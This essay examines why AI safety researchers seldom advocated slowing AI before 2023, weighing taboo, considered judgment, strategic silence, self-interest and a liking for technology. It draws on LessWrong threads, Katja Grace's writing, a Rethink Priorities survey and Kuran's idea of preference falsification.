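| Explanation | Private talk | Penalties for speaking | Written analysis | Opinion once somebody speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Rare and uneasy, even among friends | Disapproval for raising the subject at all | Very little, and dismissals without reasons | Moves fast, and many people say they thought so already |
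| Considered judgment | Common, with reasons on both sides | None for discussion, though weak arguments draw criticism | Reasons that outsiders can check | Moves when the reasons change |
| Strategic silence | Open support for slowdown among trusted people | Expected mainly from outsiders, such as politicians and labs | Exists, but circulates privately | Public statements change with the audience, private views hardly at all |
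| Self-interest | Freest among people with little to lose | Lost jobs, grants or friends | Tends to reach convenient conclusions | People with the most at stake move last |
| Liking for technology | Little, but without unease | None, except perhaps puzzlement | Plenty on technical work, little on politics | Moves slowly, because the idea is new to people |

More than one explanation can be true, even of the same person.

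### Hidden preferences

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of real or imagined social pressure. He used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell so suddenly in 1989. Many citizens had disliked those governments for years but kept quiet because the public seemed content.

A small example, much like one of Kuran's own, shows how quickly this can change. Suppose ten people privately want slower AI. One will say so even if nobody else does. Two will speak once two others have, and the other seven are waiting for three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten others. At first, only one person speaks. Then one of the two who wanted two companions decides that one is enough, though nobody's view of AI has changed. That makes two speakers, which brings in a third, then a fourth, and so on until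 nine people are speaking. The tenth stays silent because there are only nine others.

A person who keeps quiet about slowdown is falsifying a preference if they have a view, withhold it under pressure and know that others will take their silence for disagreement. Someone who never raises the subject because it bores them is hiding nothing, and neither is someone who says that slower AI would be good but that a campaign for it would backfire.

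### The exchange under lc's post

The most direct testimony comes from the comments on lc's LessWrong post of April 2022. lc had written of learning informally that the idea of persuading AGI researchers to stop was off limits. The first commenter to address this claim, the same one who had made the comparison with petroleum engineers, flatly denied it. This commenter had been discussing such campaigns with various people, on and off, for five years, and wrote that people took the ideas seriously and that disagreeing with an idea doesn't make it taboo.

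Somebody else answered that it did seem taboo to them. When they tried to think about the subject, they felt an inhibition they couldn't put into words. They compared it to wanting to ask a stranger a silly question without an excuse, and to how they felt when a shop clerk asked why they were buying so much canned food very early in the Covid pandemic. They suspected a "social flinch" and thought it was worth examining.

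A third participant said that effective altruism had an unwritten rule against making enemies of powerful groups, and that people enforced it strongly but hardly ever acknowledged it. Their example was the top comment on the same post, in which "Steve", probably Steven Byrnes, asked readers to treat capabilities researchers as future allies. They also claimed that an effective altruist organisation had quietly kept people out of a documentary about Covid for speaking too disrespectfully of governments.

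A fourth person had always found lc's idea obvious and was continually surprised that people didn't discuss it more. They felt free to brainstorm but perhaps somewhat inhibited about acting, because a bad campaign could make things harder for everyone.

lc then withdrew the word, explaining that it had just seemed like "a lot of weird resistance". Another reader thought "taboo" a bit strong but had known at once what lc meant. lc apparently changed the post as well, because the sentence that the first commenter quoted has "taboo" where the post now has "quasi-taboo".

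These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone who has argued about strategy for five years knows whom to talk to, while a newcomer may get odd looks for asking the same question. The people in the thread were also talking about different acts. The person who felt free to brainstorm was less sure about acting on the ideas, and lc proposed approaching researchers at their labs and asking them to stop.

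The evidence of penalties is thin. Steve's comment gave reasons for its advice, and lc agreed with part of it. The documentary had nothing to do with AI, and the participant offered no proof. Nobody in the thread named a person who had lost a job, a grant or a friend for proposing slower AI. The closest thing to a penalty was a few unflattering comparisons. One reader supposed that LessWrong's position must now be that of "AI Luddites", and another remarked that lc had independently reached some of the Unabomber's conclusions. Such remarks could discourage someone who was already nervous.

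The post's score made one reader doubt that the consensus against such campaigns was real. That reader suggested it might be a "signaling equilibrium", in which people oppose an idea mainly because they think their peers do. This is close to Kuran's account. LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI* page later listed lc's post with 687 points and 138 comments.

Votes are only a rough measure of agreement, though, because people also vote for posts they are glad to see, and those who thought lc's idea harmful may not have voted. The timing is a bigger problem, because lc posted in the same week as the PaLM and DALL-E 2 announcements and just after Yudkowsky had told LessWrong that humanity would not solve alignment. These events gave readers new reasons to want delay, so the same surge of interest would be expected whether a taboo was breaking or readers were revising a considered judgment.

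lc believed nobody had raised the subject on LessWrong before, but a user had proposed postponing AGI there in 2020 and found few allies. If a large hidden majority had only been waiting for somebody to go first, that post should have prompted some of them to speak up. Kuran could reply that one speaker isn't always enough, as in the example with ten people. But the simpler reading is that many of lc's supporters in 2022 had not wanted a slowdown in 2020.

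### Grace's diagnosis

In December 2022 Grace agreed with lc that there seemed to have been a quasi-taboo. She thought it might explain much of the lack of discussion but "still calls for its own explanation". She suggested that people worried about being uncooperative and saw slowdown as antisocial. She wrote that advocating slowdown feels like getting in the way of somebody else's project, and so seems to need more justification than working on one's own.

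Grace's diagnosis deserves some weight because she knew many of the people involved and had spent months asking them for their reasons. But she acknowledged that she saw only one part of a large community. Her impression was that people moved towards her view as she argued. This is mild evidence that people in that part of the community had not reached a considered judgment, because people who have already weighed a question don't usually give way to familiar arguments. However, they may just have been polite, or her arguments may have been better than those they had heard before.

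Elsewhere in the essay, Grace described how a norm can persist even if very few people agree with the reasons for it. In her example, political correctness, some people punish offenders out of conviction, while others do so because they fear punishment for not joining in. She did not say that the AI safety community worked this way. There is no sign of this in lc's thread, where readers openly sided with lc and nobody rebuked them for it.

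The testimony points to a mild taboo on asking AI researchers to stop, which some members felt and others didn't notice. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from Grace and a few people who chose to comment on a post about that subject. There was fairly clearly no general taboo on discussing slowdown, because too many people report having discussed it.

### Much talk and little writing

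If people held back from advocating a slowdown out of considered judgment, we would expect a lot of private discussion, and there was. Besides lc's first commenter, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy also described such discussion. He reported in 2021 that he had spent hundreds of hours over several years discussing goals for AI governance with other veterans of the field, and had found very little consensus on which goals were worth pursuing. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely.

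This fits neither a taboo nor a considered judgment well. The specialists debated slowdown for hundreds of hours, so they were not avoiding the question. But they had not reached a judgment against it either, so people in Grace's circle who said "of course not" were surer than the specialists. Some specialists may have stayed silent because they did not know whether slowdown was a good idea.

People wrote much less about slowing AI than they said about it. Stuart Russell and Toby Ord had published short reasons for preferring other approaches, and Yudkowsky had explained at length why he thought a halt was impossible. But as late as April 2023, Stein-Perlman warned in *Slowing AI reading list* (2023) that there was little research on whether or how to slow AI. He wrote that there were "no experts" on the subject, only some people who might be worth talking to, including himself. LessWrong's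 readers gave the list 47 points, about a fifteenth as many as lc's post. The difference suggests that far more people enjoyed hearing somebody raise the question than wanted to work on it, although reading lists are seldom popular.

A taboo would explain this shortage, but so would the small size of the field. Perhaps 100 people worked on non-technical AI safety in 2022, and many important questions had nobody working on them. Still, whether to slow AI down was an important question for people who expected AI to kill them, and they had time to write a great deal about other topics, such as decision theory.

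Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders, made the most systematic attempt to find out what the specialists thought. In October and November 2022, it sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable, and 107 (47%) answered. It asked them for their "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity could get through the development of transformative AI with good long-term results. It also asked how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was and when transformative AI would arrive.

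The largest part of the survey concerned 53 "intermediate goals". The organisers defined these as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a single intervention. Their example from global health was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each goal. This wording is well suited to finding hidden preferences, because a person can privately favour funding something they would never endorse publicly.

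The public announcement of March 2023 doesn't list the 53 goals or give practitioners' answers, so it doesn't show how they felt about slowing AI. Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate folder, available on request, and required readers to follow a policy on sharing them. One organiser approved every request, usually within a day, and in July 2023 opened the folder to anybody with the link, partly because the balance of risks and benefits seemed to have changed.

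Shortly before ChatGPT's release, more than a hundred specialists were willing to answer detailed questions about strategy, and the organisers preferred not to broadcast their answers. If people kept quiet about slowdown for strategic reasons, we would expect written analysis of this sort to circulate among trusted readers. But the organisers' caution covered AI governance in general, and there is no sign that slowdown was the reason for it. In a comment on *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, one of the team wrote that ChatGPT and later events had changed the field so much that readers might notice "some odd omissions".

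Some practitioners also had a coherent reason to avoid campaigning that didn't depend on discomfort with the subject. A commenter on lc's post pointed out that dozens of people were already doing outreach, mostly to governments and partly to labs. Part of the plan was to become the experts a government calls when something goes visibly wrong, since governments in a crisis will accept drastic measures, as they did with Covid lockdowns. The commenter guessed that officials would trust these experts less if they had previously stirred up grassroots protest.

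Considered judgment best explains the positions of people who gave their reasons. Yudkowsky is the clearest case. He was willing to tell his readers that they were all going to die, so he was not keeping quiet about slowdown for fear of seeming rude. The first commenter under lc's post, who changed sides and explained why, is another example. The explanation is weak for the community as a whole, because the specialists disagreed and many others seem to have taken the answer on trust.

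### The charge of strategic silence

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and a co-author who signed himself Gabe accused much of the community of hiding what it believed. Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI safety company, and had earlier helped found EleutherAI, the group lc had argued with. Leahy and Gabe said they had talked about a pause with safety researchers, investors, business contacts and politicians, and that too many of them thought stopping AGI would be great but wasn't feasible, so they would push for something that was. According to Leahy and Gabe, these people also thought that asking for too much would make others take them less seriously, so they would be tactical about what they said without stating anything false.

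Leahy and his co-author, Gabe, called this lying. By their definition, a person lies by hiding beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false. They objected especially to safety researchers who praised responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's more loudly than they admitted that a saner world would stop. Politicians and others had told the two that they were a minority even within AI safety. They argued that each person who kept quiet made it harder for the next to speak, as Kuran would have expected.

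In the most popular reply, a commenter objected to the word "lying", arguing that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and deceives nobody unless they deny wanting $20. An animal advocate added that social movements would get nowhere if they refused to compromise. These replies defend people who support a second-best policy against the charge of lying, but not someone who lets a politician go on believing that hardly anybody wants a stop.

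Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and in the labs' safety teams believed that AGI progress should stop. If they didn't, they had nothing to hide, and the accusation would misrepresent honest disagreement as "secret dishonesty". This objection is stronger. Bensinger's 2021 survey suggests that many researchers put the risk well above 10%, but a person can believe that and still think a halt would make matters worse.

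Leahy and Gabe had singled out Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, as "the loudest silence". On the day their post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano published his view. He thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause could significantly reduce the risk if the world were united behind it, which it wasn't. A pause on large training runs in the West alone would have more ambiguous effects, because it would create an overhang and might push development to places with laxer rules. He also thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already have policies that would often cause temporary pauses.

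His statement partly supports each side. He thought a pause would be good under the right conditions, which people who knew him only as a supporter of scaling policies might not have guessed. But he also had detailed reasons for not campaigning for one, and others could dispute them.

A commenter who tried to explain the accusers' suspicions recalled Sam Altman's appearance before the US Senate in May 2023. A senator quoted Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman AI but then turned to jobs, and Altman did the same. After the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, Altman said that it was causing "significant harm to the world". He seems to have softened his opinion of how dangerous AI is for his audience, but he was not hiding a wish to slow it.

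All this happened after the years of restraint, but an earlier sign of the same behaviour came in 2022, when some people agreed with Kerry Vaughan but thought he shouldn't voice his view. The evidence is good enough to conclude that some people kept quiet for strategic reasons, but nobody has shown how many. Leahy and his co-author had a cause to promote, and they named hardly any of the people they had talked to.

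### Wanting a slowdown and saying nothing

The explanations are hardest to separate when someone thinks a slowdown would be good but says nothing because they judge that advocating it would do harm. This person is strategically silent about slowdown because of a considered judgment about campaigning. An outsider could not tell them from someone who is afraid of their colleagues.

Their answer to a colleague who asks directly is more revealing. They are falsifying their view if they reply that the idea is silly, but not if they say, "Yes, I'd like AI to go more slowly, but a campaign would backfire", and then the colleague can argue with them.

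In a public discussion in 2023, Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, said that he too would like AI development to go more slowly and that public advocacy of strong governance could be valuable. But he feared that campaigning for a pause would turn a community of curious researchers into a gloomy activist movement that opposed useful work. Because he said this publicly, readers could challenge it. They replied that advocacy can be fun and that the two futures he imagined would be just as persuasive if the good and bad outcomes were swapped. One asked him to display his employer more prominently, and he did so within the hour.

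A sincere judgment against advocacy can still depend on other people's silence. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers would like a campaign but think it would do harm with fewer than 40 supporters. If only ten have said they would like one, the other 50 will conclude that support is too thin and stay quiet. Their conclusion is reasonable given what they can see, but it is wrong. A considered judgment is supposed to change with the facts, but these researchers can't learn how much support there is until more of them speak.

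The first commenter hoped that a coordinated group would plan any campaign, which would require its members to first admit to one another that they wanted a slowdown. A norm against careless advocacy therefore does good only if people can discuss the subject fairly openly in private, and those who found it awkward even to think about were not having those discussions.

### Self-interest and a liking for technology

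If self-interest were the main reason for the silence, people with no ties to the labs should have spoken up first. lc and the user who called himself Norman Borlaug both wrote under pseudonyms, which fits this explanation, but MIRI's behavior is harder to reconcile with it. Its staff had no jobs at AI companies to protect and were blunter about the danger than anyone, yet they did not campaign for a slowdown before 2023. They did rely on Open Philanthropy for money, but people worried mainly about offending a funder would hardly have written *AGI Ruin*.

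Self-interest can also have nothing to do with money. Grace included the pleasure of working out how minds work well enough to build one, which she called an incredibly deep project that feels right to take part in. A reader of lc's post wondered how many people secretly didn't want AI to slow down because its progress kept proving them right. This reader had spent hundreds of hours reading about the danger, couldn't change anything, and wanted at least the satisfaction of saying "told you so".

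Motives of this kind surely had some influence, and researchers at the labs also had the usual financial ones. The case of MIRI is fairly strong evidence that self-interest wasn't the whole explanation. Nobody knows how much it contributed, because people seldom know how much self-interest shapes their own views.

The community's liking for technology goes back to its founders. Before he became known for warning about AI, Nick Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association, which advocated using technology to improve human beings. Yudkowsky set up his institute to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. People who joined them probably tended to share their hopes. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe included permanently failing to develop advanced technology. By that definition, giving up AI forever could be an existential catastrophe, but a 20-year delay would not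 be.

Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that writers on existential risk usually preferred differential progress but had never properly explained why it would be easier than a ban or moratorium. Grace noticed that people who sincerely valued what technology had done for humanity found it painful to be on the same side as Luddites, even superficially. She also suspected a general habit of treating any nonzero force as overwhelming, which would explain why people dismissed temporary delays and imperfect rules. She added that this might be unfair.

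These habits plausibly explain why many clever people spent years on alignment without giving slowdown much thought. The explanation fits several separate observations, but the evidence is circumstantial, since nobody compared the community with a similar group of worried people who didn't like technology. The habits explain the unease less well, because people don't feel uneasy about an idea they have never considered, and the commenter who felt inhibited had clearly considered this one.

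### A taboo in the other direction

By 2026 one reader was making the opposite complaint. Commenting on Bostrom's paper about the best time to launch superintelligence, the reader predicted that LessWrong would receive it badly because it broke "a major taboo in the community". The supposed taboo was against pointing out that a pause would probably harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress.

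The tests that give evidence against a general taboo in 2022 give at least as much evidence against this one. Other readers answered the critic at length, disputing the claim that LessWrong's members cared little about their own lives and families, and arguing over whether delaying a cure amounts to harming the patient. The critic replied many times and conceded that the case for speed depended largely on the risk being low. Bostrom, one of the most prominent people in the field, had published the argument under his own name more than a decade earlier.

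In 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum still said that people who spoke up for slower AI seemed to be "implicitly branded" as fringe. So within about a year, people on both sides of the question felt that the community was shunning them. They may both have been right about different circles. More likely, holding an unpopular opinion among friends feels much the same whether the friends have forbidden the subject or merely disagree. That is a reason to give less weight to what people say they felt and more to whether anyone was penalized for speaking.
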